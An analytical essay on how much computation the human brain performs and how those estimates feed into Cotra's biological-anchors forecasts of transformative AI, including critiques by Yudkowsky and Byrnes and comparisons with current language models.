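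Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do anything as useful as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules per second, which implies less than 2e19 FLOP/s. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, so ten release hundreds of times the Landauer limit for one bit. A V100 chip uses about a billion times that limit per FLOP, so a brain using ten ATP molecules per FLOP would still be millions of times more efficient.

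Some biological processes can get much closer to the limit. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, each step in assembling a protein uses only about ten times the minimum energy. So the inefficiency of spikes doesn't mean that all the brain's machinery is inefficient. But the brain is warm, relies on diffusion and has to amplify signals above noise, all of which make nearly reversible computation harder.

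Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, was less willing to rule it out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he suggested that chemical reactions close to equilibrium might do useful work while releasing less than kT per operation, and that gradual changes in synapses might also be more efficient than spikes. He knew of no evidence that such processes matter to thinking, and none that excludes them.

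Frank disagreed only mildly, however. He thought it reasonable to assume that these effects, if they exist, add only a little to the compute needed for a simulation. He saw no sign that biology does anything like what reversible-computing engineers are attempting, and he leaned weakly towards thinking that a digital model of thought could leave such processes out.

Carlsmith concludes that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to require more than about 7e21 FLOP/s, and that even 1e20 is probably more than enough. He relies mainly on the experts' judgement about biological hardware, which would be nearly as persuasive without the Landauer limit.

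### The dispute over brain efficiency

If the brain is far from the limits of efficiency, computers could keep improving long after they match it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the gap is about a factor of a million. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that for its size the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit, which would leave much less room for rapid improvements in hardware.

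The Landauer limit, the minimum energy per bit, is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argues that a bit with so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, and that reliable bits need closer to 1 electronvolt. Ordinary wires add to the total because they lose energy along each tiny stretch that a signal crosses. He estimates that all the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts if the brain can tolerate more errors.

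He then treats each event at a larger synapse as an analog multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. This needs around 100,000 charge carriers to keep noise low enough, and the brain's synapses would together use at least 0.1 to 1 watt. By his figure, the whole brain uses only about ten watts, so he concludes that it can't be wasting much energy.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each of these minimums. It argues that storing a bit reliably takes more energy, but that a device can recover most of that energy when erasing the bit, so the unavoidable loss is still 0.02 electronvolts. It also points out that physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog. A digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy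 either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which lose all of a bit's energy when they erase it. He believes brains do the same. He considered superconducting wires and reversible machines too impractical to matter in the near future. When a commenter objected that "thermodynamic limits" suggests a much stronger claim, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

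The critics are right about the laws of physics. Cannell's position is a claim about which machines people can build, and it could still be roughly correct for chips that resemble today's. But it can't serve as independent evidence for a low brain compute figure, because he gets the brain close to the limit partly by assuming, as the simple count does, that a synaptic event is equivalent to about one multiplication, or at most a handful of simple operations. If each event did a thousand times as much computation, the same method would give an energy requirement far above what the brain uses, so either the assumption about events or the method would have to be wrong.

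Cannell also calculates that a GPU would use 300 kilowatts just to read a brain-sized set of weights from its memory 100 times a second. That is a serious obstacle to running such a network cheaply on ordinary chips, but this power goes to moving the weights and would be the same if the arithmetic used no energy.

### Which estimates the energy budget excludes

The firing-rate argument is strong enough to reject the rates of 10 to 200 events per synapse per second used in the four older counts. Rates of 100 or more would require at least dozens of times the cortex's energy supply, and even 10 is several times too high. The same objection applies to the 2025 estimate based on maximum firing rates. These totals might still be right if each event needs more compute than was assumed.

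The Landauer limit doesn't strictly rule out any of the estimates, but it makes the most extreme ones hard to believe. Tuszynski's 1e28 operations per second in microtubules would take about 30 megawatts if each operation erased one bit. To run on the brain's 20 watts, nearly all of them would have to be reversible. The roadmap's figures of 1e25 FLOP/s and above could still be right for the compute needed to simulate the brain, but it seems very unlikely that a computer needs that much to do the brain's tasks.

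The figure of 2e21 FLOP/s from the seven-layer fitted network is also doubtful. A brain doing the equivalent of that much arithmetic would get about ten FLOPs from each ATP molecule, while Christiano expected one FLOP to take at least ten molecules. This energy objection is weaker than the objection that much smaller networks can imitate the same cell, but it doesn't depend on anyone's model of a neuron.

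Below about 1e19 FLOP/s, the brain's energy use gives little reason to prefer one estimate to another. Dividing Lennie's figure of 2.4e9 ATP per spike among 17,500 synapses gives about 140,000 ATP per synapse. Even at ten ATP per FLOP, that would be enough for 14,000 FLOPs per spike through synapse, and Carlsmith's upper estimate uses only 100. The brain's energy supply could therefore support the smaller fitted networks, at around 1e18 FLOP/s, and perhaps even learning rules that update every synapse each millisecond.

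## How a brain compute figure becomes a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses a brain compute figure to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. The calculation can magnify errors in that figure. In its most heavily weighted part, a brain figure ten times higher increases the training compute required by a factor of about 60.

### From running a model to training it

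For this main line of argument, which Cotra calls the neural-network anchors, the calculation has five steps:

1. The brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, in line with Carlsmith's median.
2. A transformative model needs about ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.
3. A network of that size has about 3e14 parameters.
4. The number of training examples it needs grows with the number of parameters, raised to the power of about 0.8.
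5. Each example takes as long as the horizon length, which is how much experience the model needs before it learns whether one attempt went well.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words of text. The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant.

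The factor of ten in the second step allows for engineers being worse designers than evolution. Paul Christiano had compared some human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra's factor is at the low end of the range for energy use.

For the third step, Cotra started from existing networks, which perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter each time they produce an output. She expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 outputs per second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s per parameter, so a model running on 1e16 FLOP/s could have from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, because engineers would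 prefer fewer parameters if that reduced the data they needed.

To see how the formula works, take a horizon of about nine hours and a K of 1,700, the value Cotra uses in an example about learning video games:

- Training examples: 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 = about 6.5e14
- Length of each example: about 32,000 subjective seconds
- Training compute: 1e16 × 32,000 × 6.5e14 = about 2e35 FLOP

Cotra's own median for horizons around this length is 3e34, about seven times lower, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying their central values.

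### The horizon length

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word can be scored on each prediction immediately. One that answers customer service calls might have to work for a few minutes at most before it can be scored, while one that runs a research project might have to work for months.

She considered horizons of months or years because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution developed that ability over many generations, and it may take about a generation of experience to tell which of two similar learners is better.

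Developers can also shorten the horizon. They can reward a model for steps that usually lead to success later, or split long tasks into short ones. Some skills that a model learns on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players in a game that typically lasts about 20 minutes.

A model will probably need a mixture of short and long examples, but nobody knows the right mixture, and the average length is very sensitive to it. Suppose some fraction of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. A fraction of 0.8 gives an average of 15 minutes, while 0.2 gives an average of 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

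Cotra therefore divided horizons into three ranges and treated each as a separate anchor. The short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium range up to about 12 days, and the long range up to about 32 years.

### The six anchors

The other three anchors replace parts of this calculation with other quantities from biology.

The lifetime anchor uses the compute that a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, that is 1e24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because AI systems need far more experience than people to learn a task. She then gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had taken about 1e23 FLOP to train, and if a transformative model took only slightly more, someone would probably have built one already. This adjustment raised the median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

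The genome anchor uses the neural-network formula but sets the number of parameters to 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes, not all possible brains. The anchor assumes horizons of 1 to 32 years.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons.

Her weight for each anchor is the probability that it best describes the least compute that would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. The last column is a new calculation of how the medians change if the brain figure is 1e21 instead of 1e15.

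| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Grows with the brain figure to the power of | Median if the brain figure is 1e21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 1 | 1e33 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 1.8 | 6e41 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 1 | 3e39 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 1.8 | 2e45 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 1.8 | 6e48 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | about 0 | about 1e41 |

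The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. (The lifetime median rises by only five orders of magnitude because, at 1e33, it would need no adjustment for what companies can already afford.) A 2022 summary of the model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives slightly different medians, and weights of 15% and 20% for the short and long horizons.

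The medium-horizon anchor is near the middle of the range and has the most weight, so it largely determines the median date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), dropping all the other anchors would give almost the same result.

### What a higher brain figure does to each anchor

The lifetime and genome anchors rise in proportion to the brain figure. The lifetime anchor is the brain's total compute over 32 years, so it rises tenfold if the brain computes ten times as much each second. The genome anchor fixes the number of parameters, so the brain figure changes only the compute for each second of training.

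In the neural-network anchors, a higher brain figure raises training compute in two ways. A model ten times as big takes ten times as much compute to run through each example. It also has ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many examples. Training compute therefore rises by a factor of 63, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, which Cotra rounds to two. Raising the brain figure from 1e15 to 1e21 adds 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 orders of magnitude to training compute.

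The power of 1.8 is right only if a brain that does more computation also has more to learn. Some of the proposed additions to the simple count add computation without adding anything to learn. For example, updating every synapse each millisecond might take 1,000 times as much compute, but the number of synaptic strengths to learn stays the same. If the artificial model's number of parameters also stays the same, its training compute rises by three orders of magnitude instead of 5.4. The same applies to electric fields, electrical synapses and any ion channel behaviour that genes fix in advance.

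Cotra acknowledges that a program can do a lot of computation with few parameters, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. Her fixed ratio of computation to parameters reflects how engineers usually build neural networks. So for someone who believes the brain compute figure is 1e21 because of detail within cells, training compute could increase by 6 to 10.8 orders of magnitude.

### The evolution anchor as a ceiling

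Cotra's estimate for evolution doesn't include the human brain figure. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals alive at a time × 1e4 FLOP/s each = 1e41 FLOP

Raising the figure for human brains alone would barely change this. About 1e11 people have ever lived. If each person's brain had performed 1e21 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, the total would be 1e41 FLOP higher, which would only double it. Including the brains of other mammals would add more.

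But the nematode figure also comes from a count of synapses, about 7,500 of them, and Cotra assigns each one roughly one FLOP per second. If the human figure is 1e21 FLOP per second because each synapse does a million times more computation than in the simple count, the same is presumably true of worms, and the evolution anchor rises to 1e47 FLOP.

It therefore matters why the brain figure is high. If the reason is something special about large neurons in the human cortex, such as their dendrites, the evolution anchor stays near 1e41, below all three neural-network medians in the last column of the table. Cotra is about 90% confident that a transformative model would need no more compute than evolution used. Anyone who agrees can't also expect the model to need 2e45 FLOP, so the medium-horizon estimate should rise only to about 1e41, an increase of 6.5 orders of magnitude instead of 10.8.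 If the reason applies to all synapses, the evolution anchor rises to 1e47, which allows the full increase.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) tried to lower this ceiling by considering energy. They built on a calculation by Ege Erdil, who treated the Earth as a computer running on sunlight for a billion years. Erdil used the Landauer limit to convert the energy into computation, made large deductions for waste, and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt instead assumed that this energy did as much computation per joule as a human brain or a whole human body. They considered this generous, since most sunlight never powers computation. Their upper bounds were 6e40 FLOP using the brain and 2e40 using the body, both slightly below Cotra's 1e41.

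These bounds are hard to reproduce. By Erdil's figure, the Earth receives about 4e24 joules of sunlight per year. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule, so a billion years of sunlight would give 2e47 FLOP. A single year would give 2e38, which is close to Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess of 9e37 for the brain method. They may have counted one year of sunlight instead of a billion. If so, the corrected bound is far too high to be useful.

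Even if the numbers behind the bound are right, it can't count against a high estimate of brain compute, because it depends on how many FLOPs a brain gets from a joule and so rises in proportion to that estimate. Lowering the ceiling from 1e41 to 2e40 is also a change of only 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### When someone can afford it

The last step is to estimate when a developer could pay for the training. Karnofsky put the price in 2021, for a model ten times the size of a brain and tasks lasting days to months, at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the world's wealth. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Epoch AI gives her assumptions as follows:

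- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by about six orders of magnitude.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Multiplying these trends together gives the growth of effective compute, which is physical compute times the gains from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025. That factor falls to about 1.7 when spending reaches its limit, and to 1.3 if prices also stop falling.

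With these trends, the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and the chance doesn't reach 90% until after 2100. Cotra assumed that if transformative AI needs more compute than even the evolution anchor estimates, it won't arrive this century.

### Converting orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1 / log₁₀(g) years to grow by one order of magnitude. That is one year if compute grows tenfold annually and 3.3 years if it doubles annually.

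Recent growth has been much faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold each year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold each year since 2024. Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate, also based on Epoch AI's data, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, compared with Cotra's 1.3.

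The next table combines these rates in different ways. The last column shows the delay caused by raising the brain figure from 1e15 to 1e21, if training compute rises by the full 10.8 orders of magnitude and growth stays constant.

| What continues | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order | Years for 10.8 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and algorithms at recent rates (5 × 3) | 15× | 0.9 | 9 |
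| Chip sales and algorithms at recent rates (2.5 × 3) | 7.5× | 1.1 | 12 |
| Chip performance per dollar and algorithms at recent rates, with flat spending (1.49 × 3) | 4.5× | 1.5 | 17 |
| Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 2.5× | 2.5 | 27 |
| Flat spending, with algorithms at Cotra's slower rate (1.49 × 1.3) | about 2× | 3.3 | 36 |

A millionfold difference between estimates of the brain's compute can therefore delay the forecast date by anywhere from about one decade to nearly four. If the compute required for training rises only in proportion to the brain estimate, the delay is 9 years if available compute grows 4.5-fold a year and 20 years if it doubles each year.

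Smaller disagreements about brain compute change the date much less. Moving from Carlsmith's median of 1e15 FLOP/s to the top of his main range, 1e17, raises the training compute needed by at most 3.6 orders of magnitude. That increase takes about 5.5 years if training compute grows 4.5 times a year, or 12 years if it doubles each year. Moving down to 1e13 brings the date forward by the same amount, provided the model still needs more compute than developers already have.

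### If growth slows first

The fastest rates in the table can't last for ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, as the cost of training has, it would roughly equal today's world economy in under four years.

Growth in training compute may slow even sooner. It has outpaced chip sales partly because a few companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their share could grow at most three- to fivefold. If it doubles each year, it will reach that limit in about two years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

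Developers have also been training models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

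A slowdown in compute growth delays the forecast date more for high estimates of the brain figure than for low ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year for ten years and then doubles each year. Suppose also that, with a brain figure of 1e15, a transformative model needs 100,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run so far.

(Five orders is not far from what Cotra's medium-horizon anchor implies. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. With five years of threefold improvements in algorithms, this is equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP in 2020, which is 5.4 orders below the anchor's median.)

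The five orders of magnitude take about 8 years, all at the fast rate. A brain figure of 1e21 requires 15.8 orders. Compute grows by 6.5 orders in the first ten years, and the remaining 9.3 take another 31 years at the slow rate, for a total of 41 years. The higher brain figure delays the date by 33 years, almost twice the 17-year delay that would result if the fast growth continued. The delay depends much more on how fast compute grows in the 2030s and later than on how fast it is growing now.

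### How much of the spread comes from the brain

If neuroscientists settled the brain compute figure, how much more precise a forecast became would depend on how uncertain its other inputs are.

When several independent uncertainties multiply together, their spreads in orders of magnitude combine as squares. Here, a spread is one standard deviation, so for a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of the probability is within one spread of the middle. Suppose a forecaster is uncertain about the brain figure by one order, which becomes 1.8 orders of training compute. Suppose the horizon length adds a spread of two orders and algorithms add one. These are invented inputs, though the one for horizons is reasonable, as Cotra's weights on her three ranges imply a spread of about 2.4. Then:

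- Total spread: √(1.8² + 2² + 1²) = 2.9 orders
- With the brain figure known exactly: √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 orders

Knowing the brain compute figure exactly would narrow the spread of forecast dates by only about a fifth. The spread would fall from 4.4 years to 3.4 if compute grows 4.5 times a year, and from 9.5 years to 7.4 if it doubles each year.

This result depends on the forecaster already being fairly confident about the brain figure. If the figure has a spread of two orders of magnitude, knowing it exactly would narrow the forecast by almost half. If the spread is four orders, it would narrow the forecast by 70%. Carlsmith's probabilities are closer to the four-order case, at least for high figures. He gives a chance of up to 30% that the figure is above 1e17, and in a bell-shaped distribution centred on 1e15, a 30% chance would imply a spread of about four orders. A forecaster who shares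 his doubts would gain a lot from better neuroscience, mainly by ruling out the highest figures.

The calculation also leaves out uncertainty about growth. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model used fixed values for trends in prices and algorithms. It reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, presumably because she assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025, but that the actual factor was 10.7. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. With growth of 4.5 times a year, the brain figure would have to be wrong by a factor of about 4,000 to change the date by as much.

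### Why the doubt mostly affects late dates

Most of the disputed biology could only raise the simple count. If dendrites, chemical signals or complicated synapses matter more than expected, the brain figure rises by several orders of magnitude; otherwise it stays roughly the same. A forecaster who takes these possibilities seriously should therefore assign some probability to a much higher figure, rather than raise every estimate a little. The brain may also use far less compute than the simple count suggests, but that is a separate uncertainty.

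That changes the median only slightly. Suppose, for example, that one forecaster is certain the brain figure is 1e15, while another gives 1e15 a 70% chance, 1e19 a 20% chance and 1e21 a 10% chance. These probabilities are invented, but they roughly follow Carlsmith's. Both forecasters expect to need five more orders of magnitude of effective compute if the figure is 1e15, with a spread of 2.2 orders from horizons and algorithms. Both expect effective compute to grow by a factor of 4.5 a year for ten years and a factor of 2 a year after that.

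| | Certain of 1e15 | Unsure about biological detail |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of enough compute | after 5 orders, 8 years | after 6.3 orders, 10 years |
| 90% chance of enough compute | after 7.9 orders, 14 years | after 14.6 orders, 37 years |

The second forecaster's median is only two years later than the first's, because most of their probability is still on 1e15. But the date by which they are 90% confident is more than two decades later, because the 1.8 power magnifies the high figures and the last eight orders of magnitude come after growth has slowed.

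The evolution anchor would shorten this tail for a forecaster who accepts it as a ceiling. If a transformative model never needs more than 1e41 FLOP, and the gap of five orders of magnitude ends at the medium-horizon median of 3e34, then the second forecaster waits for at most 11.5 orders of magnitude. The 90% date moves from 37 years away to about 27. But if the extra computation happens at every synapse, in worms as well as people, the ceiling rises too and the 90% date stays 37 years away.

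## Whether a brain compute figure should guide forecasts

These late dates matter only if the brain's compute is a reasonable guide to how much compute AI will need. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined debate with forecasters from 1988 to 2020, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it is no guide at all. If he is right, the dispute over dendrites and glia is irrelevant to forecasts.

### Two ways of using computation

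Yudkowsky starts with Moravec's 1988 estimate that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and AI to match people at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but AI did not match people around then.

A better brain compute figure would not have made Moravec's forecast correct. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, computers become a thousand times faster every ten years. At that rate, a brain figure of 1e15 moves Moravec's date to about 2017, and 1e17 moves it to about 2023. Every value in Carlsmith's main range therefore gives a date that passed without human-level AI.

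In Yudkowsky's view, when AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available compute but not the other two. The brain provides a single data point, about the methods evolution used. Later forecasters tried to correct Moravec by counting the compute used by evolution or needed to train a brain-sized network. Yudkowsky thinks they repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity.

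Yudkowsky compares compute with power, arguing that in both cases "the resource gets consumed differently" in brains and in AI systems. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about how cells and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. We know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, but that gives us no reason to expect the amounts to match.

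The comparison shows that a shared resource isn't enough to justify a forecast. But compute is probably more informative than power. An engineer can halve a chip's power use without changing the program it runs, whereas the number of operations depends on how the program does the task. Artificial networks also loosely resemble the brain, which is some reason to expect the two amounts of compute to be related, though it doesn't establish how closely.

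Yudkowsky is also confident that someone who knew how could build a human-level mind using fewer operations per second than the brain does. His reason is that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once that a chip could do one after another. A fast machine that works in sequence can imitate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse is often impossible.

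He finds it wildly implausible that intelligence requires simulating every neurotransmitter molecule. But he would not be very surprised to learn that some fast and important process inside neurons, perhaps involving DNA, needs a lot of computation.

Yudkowsky's last objection is to Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. He points out that, on this assumption, someone with the methods of 2006 and about 50 times as much compute could have matched the AI of 2021, which he finds absurd. Later measurements weaken this objection. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as recent estimates suggest, 15 years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 14 million. It is still doubtful that any amount of compute would have made the methods of 2006 work as well, so a single rate of improvement probably misses some cases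 where new algorithms made something possible for the first time.

### Limits on dates rather than predictions

Karnofsky defends Cotra's method in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says it estimates when one very expensive way to build transformative AI, training an enormous network, will become affordable, without assuming that developers will build it that way. If that approach would work, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper one by then. The date is therefore a soft upper limit, as he had already argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021).

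Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate. She thought cheaper methods could bring transformative AI sooner, but that problems compute doesn't solve, such as a shortage of data or slow safety testing, could delay it. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years and understate it after several decades.

Yudkowsky answers that an upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy method works at all. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Language models have since gone far beyond that level, which favours Karnofsky, although developers have also changed how they train them. Astral Codex Ten judged that nothing by 2026 amounted to the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. The closest was a jump in the length of tasks AI could do, starting around 2024, when models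 began using more compute to work through a problem before answering.

The biology matters more when a forecaster uses the anchors as upper limits, because an upper limit needs a brain compute figure that is very likely to be enough, while a central estimate can use the most likely figure. By Carlsmith's probabilities, 90% confidence requires about 1e21 FLOP/s rather than 1e15. This moves the limit about one to four decades later, so it hardly constrains a forecast.

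Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagree about the track record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cites a half-joking law, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict human-level AI in 30 years. Cotra's median was 30 years away when she published it. Karnofsky replies that past forecasts don't fit the law closely, and that people who used Cotra's report reached medians ranging from under 15 years to 40 years. He also considers Moravec's forecast impressive for 1988, when most people would have said human-level AI was nowhere near. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by a group of AI forecasters, agrees that the method has a surprisingly good record. It notes that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used brain estimates around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

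A roughly correct forecast is weak evidence for the brain compute figure it used, because its errors can cancel. Kurzweil used 2e16 operations per second and Moravec used 1e13, and they also made different assumptions about hardware.

### Learning in one lifetime

Cotra gave only 5% weight to the lifetime anchor, which compares training compute with the computation a brain performs while growing up. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, argues for taking it more seriously.

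He asks what would follow if human intelligence relied on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and if researchers eventually understood it. He doesn't fully believe these assumptions. If they are true, the data and compute that current networks need are a poor guide to what the new algorithm would need. A machine using it should learn from about as much experience as a person does.

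Cotra estimated that one lifetime of brain compute, 1e24 FLOP, would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She multiplied the compute by 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s is already an estimate for a computer doing the brain's work. Byrnes roughly estimates that a computer of that speed would use 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by 1,000 would raise that to 200 megawatts.

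He expects the right multiplier to be below one, because running an algorithm directly takes less compute than simulating the neurons that run it. His example is a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. A programmer could replace the whole circuit with one line of code:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Byrnes concludes that training could plausibly cost less than $10 million, and that industrial systems could follow within ten years of understanding the algorithm. He uses "plausibly" to mean a probability above about 25%.

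The cost of training rises in proportion to the brain figure. At Cotra's 2019 prices and with a multiplier of one, training would cost $1 billion if the brain figure is 1e17 and $10 trillion if it is 1e21. Whether the higher figures are relevant depends on what the extra biology does. A programmer can leave it out if it is only the brain's way of carrying out a simple step, like the 30 neurons, but may have to include thousands of chemical variables per cell if the learning algorithm itself uses them.

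We can't get a date from Byrnes's argument alone, because nobody knows when someone will discover the algorithm. If he is right, compute is already cheap enough and the delay is due to missing knowledge, as Yudkowsky says.

### Cotra's changing forecasts

In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. None of the main reasons she gave was a new estimate of the brain's compute. Her most important reason was that automating AI research might be enough to transform the world, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Automating AI research would probably take a smaller model and training on shorter tasks. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

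Cotra's largest error was in estimating how fast algorithms improve. As Astral Codex Ten explains, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on harder tasks. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

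Correcting the growth rates alone makes the forecast much earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030. The brain figure therefore didn't cause the later date, but this result doesn't confirm the figure, because 2030 hasn't arrived yet.

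Cotra now works at METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gives a 10% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, and considers it much more likely within three to five years. She defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

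In another of her 2026 posts on Planned Obsolescence, she describes the stages she expects in the automation of AI research. Within a couple of years, AI systems could carry on the research without people, even if they did it badly. A couple of years after that, removing the AI systems would slow research more than removing the people. Within one more year, people would only hinder the work. Neither post uses an estimate of the brain's compute.

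### The compute of current AI systems

We can now compare brain estimates with machines that do a wide range of mental work. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it does about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 for anyone to download, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens per second, it needs:

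2 × 3.7e10 × 50 = 3.7e12 FLOP/s

This is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17, even though the model generates text about ten times as fast as a person speaks. Relating each token to the earlier text takes some extra compute, especially for long documents.

DeepSeek-V3 uses a method called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. Yudkowsky mentioned this method in 2021 as an example of how AI might come to use compute differently, although he doubted it would lead anywhere. The method has weakened Cotra's starting assumption that networks perform 1 to 100 FLOPs per parameter for each output, since DeepSeek-V3 performs about 0.1.

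The strongest models may be much larger, and their developers seldom publish the sizes. But a model that used 1e12 parameters per token, the top of the range given earlier for the largest networks, would need only 1e14 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second. Reaching 1e21 FLOP/s at that speed would take 1e19 parameters per token.

An AI system may produce far more text than a person would while working on a problem, so comparing speed alone is not enough. The table therefore shows how many tokens DeepSeek-V3 could process with the compute a brain performs in 12 hours. The last column compares training with a lifetime of learning by dividing Grok 4's training compute, 5e26 FLOP, by the compute a brain performs in 1e9 seconds.

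| Brain compute figure | Tokens for 12 hours of brain compute | Brain lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6 million | 50,000 |
| 1e15 | 600 million | 500 |
| 1e17 | 60 billion | 5 |
| 1e21 | 600 trillion | 0.0005 |

With a brain figure of 1e15, the lifetime anchor's median is 1e28 FLOP. Developers have already passed that, because Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Since AI had not transformed the world by late 2026, Cotra's version of the anchor was probably too low.

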